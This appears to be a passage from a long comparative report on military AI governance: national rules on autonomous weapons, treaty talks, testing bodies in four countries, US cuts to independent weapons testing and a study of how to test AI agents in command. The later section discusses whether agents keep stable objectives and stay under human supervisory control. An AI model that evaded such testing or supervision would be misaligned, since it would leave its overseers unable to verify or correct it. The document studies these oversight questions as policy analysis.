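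The directive sets no pass mark for testing. The evidence must reach a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and the officials decide what that means. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, and it expressly rules out treating a weapon that never fires as the safest. A community's beliefs about risk could easily affect what level officials accept, but an outsider could not detect that influence by reading the directive.

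The army then builds and tests the munition, which is reviewed again before fielding. For this second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. The officials can no longer rely on plans. They must verify that trained crews have shown they can exercise judgement with the system, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and data. Lawyers must also have finished their review. Trials, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but putting a prototype into operational use does.

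Approval covers only the weapon and uses that the officials considered. The munition might need both reviews again if the army retrained it to attack rocket launchers or moved it from open desert to a city, or if the enemy's expected countermeasures changed enough. This rule sensibly addresses software that changes after testing, though someone still has to judge whether a change is large enough to require new reviews.

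In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. As worded, the waiver does not lift the separate requirements for testing and legal review, so the army would still have to meet them, but without three senior officials checking that it had. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A law passed in December 2024 gives Congress some view of the process by requiring annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

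American rules do not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no American rule requires a "human in the loop", although Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite one. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, area and time of an attack.

### From an unused review to the 2026 revision

Nobody used the procedure for about ten years. No weapon had needed the senior review by March 2019, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered it.

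Perhaps no service wanted such a weapon. Project managers may also have kept an operator in charge of target selection to avoid review by three under-secretaries' offices, in which case the requirement restrained them even though no review took place. Or perhaps nobody knew how to start a review. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version made a vague process usable by adding a flowchart and the working group, but set no major new limits. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought it was meant to tell commanders and project managers they could go ahead. The Pentagon would not discuss individual reviews with DefenseScoop, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever refused a weapon.

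The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gives mixed signals about the updated directive. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. Its instruction on the directive emphasises systems that respect the chain of command. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would mitigate them if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited operators' judgement. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is the one to compare with other countries' rules.

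Congress may change the rules itself. The draft defence bill described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) would write the senior review into law and specify what human judgement requires, including operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill is not hostile to autonomous weapons, as the committee drew heavily on Democratic senators Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), whose stated purposes include a policy on "maximizing autonomy".

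The House committee's draft would address a different gap by extending the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change." CSIS wants the Pentagon to go further and treat the whole software chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system. American rules would then cover much of what British rules already cover.

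The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been in the directive since 2012, under presidents of both parties, and the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted it in a text that Democrats had drafted. This continuity could reflect a lasting belief. But the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, so it may also have lasted because it places little constraint on officials.

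### The same munition under other countries' rules

The tank-hunting munition can help test how much the different wordings matter. Suppose a commander sends it into a set area for an hour and can call it off. The United States could field it after two approvals. The commander's choice of time and place might meet Britain's requirement for "context-appropriate" human involvement, depending on who else is in the area. France would probably class the munition as partially autonomous, since the commander assessed the situation and set the limits.

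China's five features, taken together, would not cover the weapon, because the commander can stop it and it attacks only tanks. A weapon that no one can stop and that kills indiscriminately is of little use to any army, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Russia once proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that excluded munitions. India's framework has criteria for judging whether the software is trustworthy, but no rule against this kind of weapon. Japan would examine the weapon most closely, because its reviewers would classify the project as high risk and ask what part humans play, though they might accept the commander's choices as an answer.

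So the same weapon could plausibly pass in all seven countries. Their rules differ mostly in procedure, meaning who has to be convinced and with what evidence. An analyst who compared only the wording on human control would find seven national styles and might miss that the rules permit much the same thing.

### Geneva, the summits and nuclear weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Russia holds that existing law is enough. India has called a binding treaty premature. China has favoured banning the use of autonomous weapons, which it defines narrowly. Germany, which has a general policy of restraint, and France have jointly proposed banning weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United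 States, Britain, Japan and several other states offered draft articles based mainly on existing law.

These groupings do not follow strategic culture closely. Japan sided with the United States despite its postwar reluctance to use force. France intervenes abroad far more readily than Germany does, yet the two shared a proposal. Alliances and European cooperation explain both pairs better.

A country's position can change quickly, as votes in the UN General Assembly show. In December 2023 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained. In November 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a further resolution on the subject. The US administration had changed by then, but American strategic culture cannot have changed that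 much in two years.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening them at the convention's review conference that November and finishing within a year. The talks collapsed on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Most states wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, but the convention requires consensus among its 128 parties, and Russia objected. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the failure to Russia.

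The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and the accord need not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. Because the conference decides by consensus, once Russia had said no, any state that privately agreed with Russia could stay quiet and avoid the blame. It is therefore hard to tell from the final decision how many other governments were relieved.

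States have found it easier to agree on non-binding texts, though less so over time. At the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. Russia was not invited. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final document, and the United States and China did not sign. The United States also launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which dozens of states have joined, most of them US allies and partners.

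US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima in November 2024, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification and does not cover early warning or intelligence analysis, where software could shape the decision long before a leader makes it. It also required little of either leader, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

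A government can withdraw a written commitment to human control almost unnoticed. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework on AI in national security that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the presidential memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance", which presumably included the framework. A 2024 law still states the principle of human control, and the rescission does not mean the Trump administration wants automated launch. The Senate draft described by the Arms Control Association would add a categorical ban on letting AI or autonomous systems decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not cover nuclear targeting.

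### Russia's refusal

The political scientist Anna Nadibaidze argued in 2022 that Russia's opposition to new rules expresses its identity as a great power. Nadibaidze studied Russian statements at the Geneva talks from 2014 to March 2022 and found two recurring ideas. The first was multipolarity, the belief that several powers should shape the world order without interference from one another. The second was Russia's wish to be recognized as an equal in world affairs. A treaty that other states designed and pressed on Russia would conflict with both ideas, whereas insisting that each state choose its own form of human control is consistent with them.

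The usual explanation for Russia's opposition to limits on these weapons is self-interest. Russia wants to develop them, has long borders to guard and an arms industry to satisfy, and sees no reason to accept limits. Nadibaidze finds this explanation incomplete. Russia is behind the United States and China in AI, and a country that is behind should want rules that hold its rivals back. If Russia opposes such rules anyway, something else must affect how its leaders weigh the benefits and drawbacks.

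The objection is a good one, but a state that is behind has reason to want a treaty only if it expects its rivals to obey. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia trails by 10 units of military capability without a treaty. The gap would shrink to 2 if everyone complied, but grow to 15 if Russia complied and its rivals secretly did not. If the rivals comply with probability *q*, the expected gap under the treaty is 2*q* + 15(1 − *q*), which is below 10 only if *q* is above 5/13, or about 38%. A government that puts the chance at 20% should refuse. (This ignores the possibility that Russia would cheat too.) Interest can therefore explain the refusal if Russian leaders are distrustful enough. Their distrust might itself come from history or identity, as Snyder thought Soviet leaders' expectations of American restraint did.

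The identity argument is harder to reconcile with other countries' behaviour. China also promotes multipolarity and wants recognition as a great power, but it has been willing to discuss a ban, though only a narrow one. The United States sees its place in the world very differently, yet it voted with Russia in 2025. This kind of great-power identity seems neither necessary nor sufficient for opposing new rules.

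Identity better explains Russia's behavior on procedure. At the March 2022 meeting, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the agenda and complained that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its delegates from taking part on equal terms. The dispute wasn't about weapons. A government that cares about equal status would be likely to start it, but so might one that wanted to waste time. Russia's preference for a forum that works by consensus is similarly ambiguous, because the consensus rule gives Russia both equal standing and a veto.

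A more basic problem is that Russia's statements to other diplomats show how it justifies its position, which may not be why it holds it. Evidence from inside the Russian government would help, such as a defence ministry assessment, written before the diplomats' speeches, of how a treaty would harm Russia militarily. Nadibaidze expected Russia's position to stay much the same, and in November 2026 it had. But the same would be expected if Russia were acting out of interest, especially after years of war in which jamming made drones that need no operator more valuable.

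### Imitation, law and cheap promises

Shared law is one possible source, among several, of the similar wording in such different countries. The duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm apply to every state, and all the governments compared here profess to respect the law of war. But shared law does not explain the reviews very well. The United States and India are not parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews, yet the United States has published the most elaborate one of the seven. The protocol also has no rule on human control of machines. It refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies that they are people but does not specify how much they must decide.

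Imitation explains the vocabulary better, at least among allies. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's 2021 principles also included responsibility, traceability, reliability and "governability". Anyone writing rules for weapons might ask for reliability, so that word is poor evidence of copying. But "governability" is an odd word for being able to switch a system off, and two organisations are unlikely to have chosen it independently a year apart. India's principles of fairness and privacy look more like civilian AI ethics, which suggests that India drew on a different source.

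The third possibility is that promises of human control are so easy to make that almost any government would make them. Whether a drone needs human approval before it attacks may depend on a software setting that no inspector can see. To use invented percentages again, if 95% of governments that will keep such a promise make it, and 90% of those that won't keep it also make it, then a promise raises the probability of good faith only from 50% to about 51%. If inspections or public records deterred most insincere governments, so that only 30% of them still promised, a promise would raise it from 50% to 76%. The target-selection records in the Senate draft would help, but only for Americans with access to them.

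By this reasoning, a government's refusals are more informative than its promises. The United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding document in A Coruña, and Russia kept diplomats in talks all night to avoid a mandate that would only have started negotiations. Governments would have had little reason to resist such texts if they thought them meaningless.

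## Who tests military AI and how independent they are

The American directive on autonomous weapons leaves senior officials to decide how much evidence is enough. They can judge only the results that reach them, which may come from people who work for those who want the weapon. A project manager whose tank-detection system is a year late could mislead them without lying by scheduling its trials for clear weather in open desert, letting the manufacturer score them, and sending up a two-page summary. To judge a test's value, an outsider needs to know who ordered it, who ran it, who saw the results, and who could have stopped fielding because of them.

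### Testing bodies in four countries

In the United States, project offices order tests and the services run most of them. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how the Pentagon divides the work. Contractors and the government share developmental testing, which the under secretary for research and engineering oversees. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have an organisation for operational testing. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees these organisations but runs no tests itself. It sets test policy, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and monitors what the services do.

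Congress created DOT&E in 1983. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces the decision to embarrassing failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and to M16 rifles whose malfunctions in combat led to deaths.

DOT&E has limited power to stop a weapon. By law, a major programme cannot enter full-rate production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported on it, but a damning report doesn't forbid production. The services can also use a weapon long before full-rate production begins. Lockheed Martin had already delivered almost 1,000 F-35 fighters when the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. Production stages restrict software even less, because a department can copy it to every computer it owns on the first day. DOT&E's main strength was publicity. The director reported to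 Congress as well as to the defense secretary, and used an unclassified annual report to name weapons that had performed badly.

Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E. The official responsible for a project orders its tests. QinetiQ, a company that was part of the defence ministry until 2001, runs many of the ranges under a contract that lasts until 2033, and ministry scientists and the services' trials units do much of the remaining work. The Defence Safety Authority, which is separate from the project teams, can order unsafe activity to stop, but it doesn't judge whether a system performs well. Under the ministry's AI rules, the riskiest projects go to ministers. Parliamentary committees and the National Audit Office can investigate afterwards, though the ministry publishes no annual account of its test results.

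Warnings can achieve little when the people who give them cannot stop a project, as with the British army's Ajax armoured vehicle. Specialists had warned about noise and vibration before both harmed soldiers during trials. The ministry's health and safety review found in December 2021 that officials had given safety less importance than cost and time. Ajax is not an AI system, but the same kind of project team would buy military AI.

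In Russia, the defence ministry orders both the weapon and its trials. The manufacturer runs preliminary trials first. A commission of military and industry representatives then conducts state trials, often at the ministry's ranges and institutes, and recommends whether the forces should accept the weapon. The ministry also has a research and test centre for robotics. Military acceptance officers (*voyenpredy*) work inside the factories, check production against the specification and can refuse a delivery. The ministry commands these officers, so the factory manager can't dismiss them. However, an officer who spends years in one plant may come to share its managers' interest in meeting the delivery plan.

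Russia's system of state trials and acceptance officers suits tanks better than software. An acceptance officer can check a gun barrel by measuring it against a drawing, but a copy of tank-detection software could match the approved version exactly and still fail in snow. Someone would have to repeat part of the state trials each time the software was retrained, and Russia has published no rule requiring this.

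Little more is public about Russia. The military standards for state trials are not widely available, and the ministry has published no state-trial results for an AI system. Problems are rarely disclosed, but in 2018 a researcher from one of the ministry's institutes told a conference that the Uran-9, a remotely controlled combat vehicle, had repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria. The military accepted it for service within about a year. Outsiders cannot tell whether engineers had fixed the faults by then or the testers' findings had little influence on the decision.

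China's Equipment Development Department, which answers to the Central Military Commission, oversees much of the buying and testing of military equipment. Rules that took effect in February 2022 set out five steps: performance tests, design certification, operational tests, approval for service, and assessment in the units that use the equipment. Test bases, such as the one at Baicheng in the north-east, handle much of the early work. Military representatives inspect products in factories, and national military standards (GJB) set technical requirements.

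State media summarised the 2022 rules and mentioned a trend towards "intelligent" equipment, but the military has not released the full text. It does not seem to have published a GJB standard for testing learned systems or any test results. The department's record is another reason for caution. Li Shangfu, who ran it from 2017 to 2022 and later became defence minister, was out of office by late 2023, and the Communist Party expelled him the next year for bribery. Nothing public connects the case with falsified tests, but a separate testing body is meant to reduce the risk that people who profit from a purchase also control the evidence about it.

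| Country | Who orders a test | Who runs it | Who can stop fielding | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Project offices, with DOT&E approving major operational test plans | Contractors, then the services' test organisations | Senior officials; the law can delay full production | The Pentagon and Congress, and until 2026 the public in part |
| Britain | The official responsible for the project | QinetiQ, ministry scientists and service trials units | Senior officials and ministers; safety regulators can halt unsafe activity | The ministry, with Parliament and auditors seeing some |
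| Russia | The defence ministry | The manufacturer, then a state commission | The ministry; acceptance officers can refuse deliveries | The ministry and the manufacturer |
| China | Military equipment departments | Test bases, then military units | Military equipment authorities | The military and the manufacturer |

None of these countries lets the people who run the trials keep a system out of service on their own authority. The United States and Britain differ from China and Russia mainly in having outside auditors who can demand documents and publish what they find (last column). Regime type predicts this difference reasonably well.

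Adamsky's approach predicted that Russia and China would direct testing from the top, and as far as anyone can see they do. But China copied its use of factory representatives from the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and its separate stage of operational testing looks a lot like the American one. Its military standard for software development, GJB 5000, draws on a model from Carnegie Mellon University. Imitation therefore explains much of the Chinese system. The American practice of letting each service run its own tests fits the cultural prediction, though each service also has an obvious interest in keeping control of them. Britain's dependence on a private company results from a privatisation rather than from any tradition that Adamsky describes.

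### The American cuts

The United States is the only one of the four whose testing bodies outsiders can follow closely from year to year, and those bodies have changed a great deal since 2025. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Before the order, the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* describes the new structure as 30 civilians, 15 military staff and a single senior leader, with no contractors. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

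The office's oversight list also shrank. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports a fall from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after years in which the number stayed between 237 and 266. Other sources give different counts. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports that the number of programmes whose operational testing DOT&E would oversee fell from 251 to 152 on the day of the new director's confirmation hearing, while Breaking Defense treats 173 as the total before the removals. By all three accounts, the office dropped at least 90 programmes. These included the army's new rifle, even though the office was created partly because of the M16.

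The office's civilian staff shrank proportionally more than its list of programmes. By Military Times figures, it had about 2.5 programmes for each civilian before the cuts (265/106) and about 5.8 afterwards (173/30). These ratios are rough because the staff figures include administrators and leave out military officers.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) examined the effects of the cuts. The office's action officers, who each assess particular weapons, told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops had become more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. GAO concluded that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of oversight.

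Much of this evidence comes from people who had just lost most of their colleagues, and GAO's published summary identifies no weapon that reached troops with a defect because of the cuts. Not every removal meant less scrutiny, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ceased to exist. In other cases, DOT&E decided while short of staff that it no longer needed to oversee the programme. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained to Hegseth in August that the department had still produced no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

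AI projects may also bypass the office through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding that programmes are supposed to complete within five years. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department was using it more. A growing share of new weapons may therefore be subject to less independent testing, even if the office gets its staff back.

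The auditors had criticised the testing system for being slow before they criticised the cuts. Their December 2025 report compared Pentagon policy with the methods of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the product and regularly ask users for feedback. The policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices, and GAO found no evidence that the programmes it sampled had adopted them. It made 13 recommendations. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five, and rejected one.

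GAO also disputed the common complaint that testing causes delay. It argued that programmes often begin with unrealistic promises and that testing exposes them, so a late test can look like the cause of a problem that already existed. If that is right, cutting testing staff will speed up fielding mostly by leaving problems for others to find later. Hegseth's November 2025 order on buying weapons called for modern test infrastructure and a more adaptable approach, both of which GAO also wanted. The order also called for less test oversight, which GAO had not recommended.

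According to the December report, officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had traditionally shared no findings with a programme until they had signed their final report, so engineers might wait to hear about a fault that testers had already found. This practice presumably protected the testers' independence, since nobody could press them to soften a draft, but it caused delays. A reformer could have opposed it without objecting to independent testing.

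### Speed as official policy

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January went further than the staff cuts by listing "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that officials must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it requires the department's AI office to track projects by how fast they deploy. Hegseth judges that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

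The strategy also calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day over that period. That is easy when a computer can check a model's answers to questions, but close to impossible when each trial needs a trained staff officer to work through a realistic plan. The deadline therefore pushes testers towards trials they can automate, which will rarely cover automation bias or anything else that depends on tired people.

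The deadline is also hard to reconcile with the department's 2024 test manual, which excludes generative AI. The department may have since written the missing procedures without publishing them. If it hasn't, it has promised to field generative AI systems within a month of release without having worked out how to test them.

The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into law, such as DOT&E's duty to approve operational test plans for major programmes. It can waive the AI manual, which is only department policy, and most of the procedures that would govern a chatbot or a planning tool. The law therefore protects the testing of expensive hardware more than the testing of software.

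Responsibility has become more concentrated as well. In August 2025 the department moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering. This official already oversaw developmental testing and in January also gained the Barrier Removal Board. One person is now in charge of promoting AI, judging whether its developmental tests are adequate, and deciding which test requirements are obstacles. This may well save time, but a tester who objects to a waiver may have to appeal to the official whose board granted it.

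Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 as a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Much of the memorandum supports this reading, but the White House also gave the defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for national-security AI, and asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

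The memorandum doesn't mention DOT&E. The defense secretary is to submit the test methods through the director of the National Security Agency, and they may remain classified. The agency specialises in codes and cyber security, so it is a sensible choice for finding out whether an enemy can steal or corrupt a model, but less obviously suited to finding out whether an infantry company can use one.

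The public has also lost most of its access to test results. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO, which has put copies online. A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the public versions would end. Members of Congress can still ask for results, but the annual report was how soldiers, journalists and allied governments could learn that an American weapon had performed badly. If publicity was the office's main strength, losing it may matter as much as losing staff.

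### Ten AI projects under audit

The first two audits dealt with weapons testing in general. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the six tenets of responsible AI that the department adopted in 2021. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

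Officials on six of the ten projects said they had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Officials on four said no requirements were aligned with the tenets. Officials on seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously once it was in use, and those on the other three did not know whether anyone would. Every project had taken at least a first step towards applying the governance tenet, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

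The first figure is easy to misread because careful teams are supposed to identify risks. The four teams that reported none may have safer systems, or they may not have looked. The other two figures are more worrying. Without written requirements, testers have nothing to test against, and if nobody monitors a learned system after fielding, any drift in its performance will go unnoticed.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are. The department had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten projects at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share between about 12% and 74%. But GAO chose ten organisations and surveyed one project from each, and it warns against generalising from the results. The answers also came from the projects' own officials, who might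 be expected to present their work favourably, so their admissions are more believable than their reassurances.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey period as 12 June to 14 August 2025. That was after Hegseth's order on DOT&E but five months before the AI strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the gaps. The 2021 tenets had been in force for four years by then, mostly under the administration that wrote them. Weak follow-through on AI safeguards therefore seems to predate the official emphasis on speed.

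The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which was meant to help with the tenets, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and its officials did not expect to fill the rest during the reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a period that spanned the change of administration. Of 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 remained unfinished in April 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, one Air Force response included a complaint that companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data or algorithms. More staff would not solve that problem unless contracts gave testers the right to inspect the models. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

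### Whether culture can change this fast

Between May 2025 and August 2026, the United States cut its independent test office to a fraction of its size, declared testing a potential blocker and ended public reports it had issued for decades. If American strategic culture had valued independent testing highly, this should not have happened so easily. By Gray's standard, a country cannot reshape real strategic culture within a decade, so the test office was only an institution that some politicians had built and others could dismantle.

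Adamsky's account fits this case only because the American traits it describes support opposite predictions about testing. An analyst could have cited respect for measurement in 2024, when 265 programmes were under oversight, and impatience for results in 2026, but could not have used either trait to predict what was coming.

Bloomfield's model of competing subcultures looks more promising, since two such subcultures are easy to recognise. One wants proof from people who have no stake in the weapon, and is strongest in Congress, the audit office and the test community. The other trusts competition, fast revision and the opinion of users, and Hegseth's strategy openly borrows its methods from technology companies. The disagreement dates back to at least 1983, when Congress imposed the test office by law because it did not trust the Pentagon to judge its own weapons. If everyone had shared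 that distrust, no law would have been needed. On this reading, the second subculture became the more influential in 2025, but the law still reflects the views of the first.

But this explanation, like others based on subcultures, is easy to construct once the winner is known. The obvious advance sign was Hegseth's arrival in January 2025, and predicting that a new secretary will pursue their own policies does not require a theory of strategic culture. An election explains most of what happened, and calling the winners a subculture adds little unless it helps to predict something else, such as which safeguards they would leave alone.

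The rival explanations don't fit the evidence especially well either. The January strategy describes a race and a wartime footing, as the threat explanation predicts, but China's military was already modernising fast in the years when the oversight list was stable. Regime type predicts that a democracy will test independently and publicly, but the United States has moved away from this while remaining a democracy. Bureaucratic interest explains why the services might welcome fewer inspectors, though the order came from the secretary. Russia had a similar reversal despite its very different tradition. Around 2010, Anatoly Serdyukov's defence ministry also treated inspectors as an expense and heavily cut the number of military acceptance officers, and his successors rebuilt the corps.

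The cuts created something close to an experiment. DOT&E stopped overseeing at least 90 programmes and kept overseeing the others, while the services' own testers remained responsible for both. If those testers keep to the same standard without outside checks, then thorough testing is a habit in the services, and organisational culture explains more than the law did. If standards fall on the programmes that lost oversight, they depended on DOT&E. The comparison would need care, because DOT&E did not choose the programmes at random. Outsiders may never be able to make it, because the public reports have ended.

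### Testing AI agents in command

All these institutions, in all four countries, developed around the decision to accept or reject a finished system after testers have examined it and reported on it. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues asked whether that still works for AI agents in military command, such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network. They drew their 240 testing practices from 26 documents and sorted them by what each one examined (safety, security and teamwork with humans, for example) and by the stage at which testers used it. For each practice, they asked which assumptions about the system it depended on. They also interviewed about a dozen experts in July and August.

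The eight assumptions fall into four groups. The first three are that testers can describe in advance what the system may do, what information it will receive and which other systems it will connect to. All three are weaker for an agent, because it chooses its own sources and can gain new tools after certification. The next three assume stability, namely that the same test gives the same result, that old evidence remains valid and that the system keeps pursuing the same objective. The seventh is that parts which work separately will work together, and the eighth is that a human supervisor can control the system.

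Testers can still collect plenty of evidence about an agent, but Richard and colleagues doubt that this evidence shows how the agent will behave in service. A project could complete every required test and form and still have little reason to believe that the results apply to the system troops will use. An auditor who checked only whether the tests took place would find nothing wrong.

They propose that testers make narrower claims, and they derive ten types. No existing method can support the broad claim that an agent gives sound advice on where to send units. Testers might be able to support a much narrower claim, for instance that in one theatre, using five named data feeds, the agent cannot propose moving a unit marked as committed, because separate software blocks the proposal. (This example is invented, but it follows the proposed method.) Testers would need to judge the whole chain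 of steps that led to an answer as well as the answer itself, and measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

Some of the evidence about an agent can only come from use, so a military has to repeat its decision to field the agent. Each decision needs a date or event after which the old evidence no longer counts, and a named person who must act at that point. As far as the public record shows, no country's system is designed to do this. The American office's legal power is clearest before full-rate production, and Russian and Chinese factory officers inspect what leaves the plant. China's final step, assessment in service, comes closest on paper, but how it works for AI is not public. In the GAO survey, officials on three of ten projects could not say whether anyone would be monitoring.

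The study acknowledges several limits. It relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps it found. Its interviewees came through personal contacts, which made them more likely to share the researchers' concerns. It identified the problem of human supervision but did not assess methods for solving it. Its sources were heavily American, British and NATO, so it doesn't show whether Chinese or Russian testers face the same difficulty, though the reasoning should apply to anyone's agents.

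In one of its scenarios, several allies each bring their own agent to a coalition, under their own rules of engagement and secrecy, and another agent combines the national agents' ordinary-language reports. This would be awkward for any national testing body, because each country could test its own agent thoroughly and still know little about how the combined system behaves. To test the whole system, the allies would have to show one another how their agents behave, including where they fail. Governments that have just stopped publishing such results may not be eager to share them with allies.

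## What armed forces buy and how they use it in war

Governments can hide test results more easily than purchases. A large order usually leaves a budget line, a contract and a delivery date, and in a democracy often a parliamentary vote. These records are a useful check on doctrine, because publishing a doctrine costs almost nothing, while a ministry that buys a weapon has less to spend on other things.

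Budgets show which kinds of AI a state will pay for. Contract conditions show what worries the buyer, since buyers don't negotiate a right to cancel over risks they consider trivial. Acceptance tests show how much proof the buyer wants, and the time between contract and first delivery shows how long it will wait for that proof. A military's response to a failure may be the most informative evidence, because it then has to choose between using the system less, checking it more and carrying on as before. Purchases seldom reveal how troops use what they receive. Evidence of that has to come from wars, and much of it is supplied by anonymous officials or people with something to sell.

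### German restraint and German drones

Germany is a hard case for the cultural account because it has a well-documented tradition of military restraint and has recently bought thousands of attack drones. Its armed forces need a mandate from parliament for every armed deployment, as the government confirmed in a written answer to members (Deutscher Bundestag, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, 2026). German politicians argued for about a decade over whether to arm drones before agreeing to it in 2022. *Master and Servant* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, 2023) describes a strategic culture in which the legitimacy and social acceptability of force matter more than what it achieves. ECFR's *Not smart enough*, an earlier survey of European thinking, placed France and Germany at opposite extremes, with France treating AI as part of geopolitical competition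 and Germany seeing it only as an economic and social issue.

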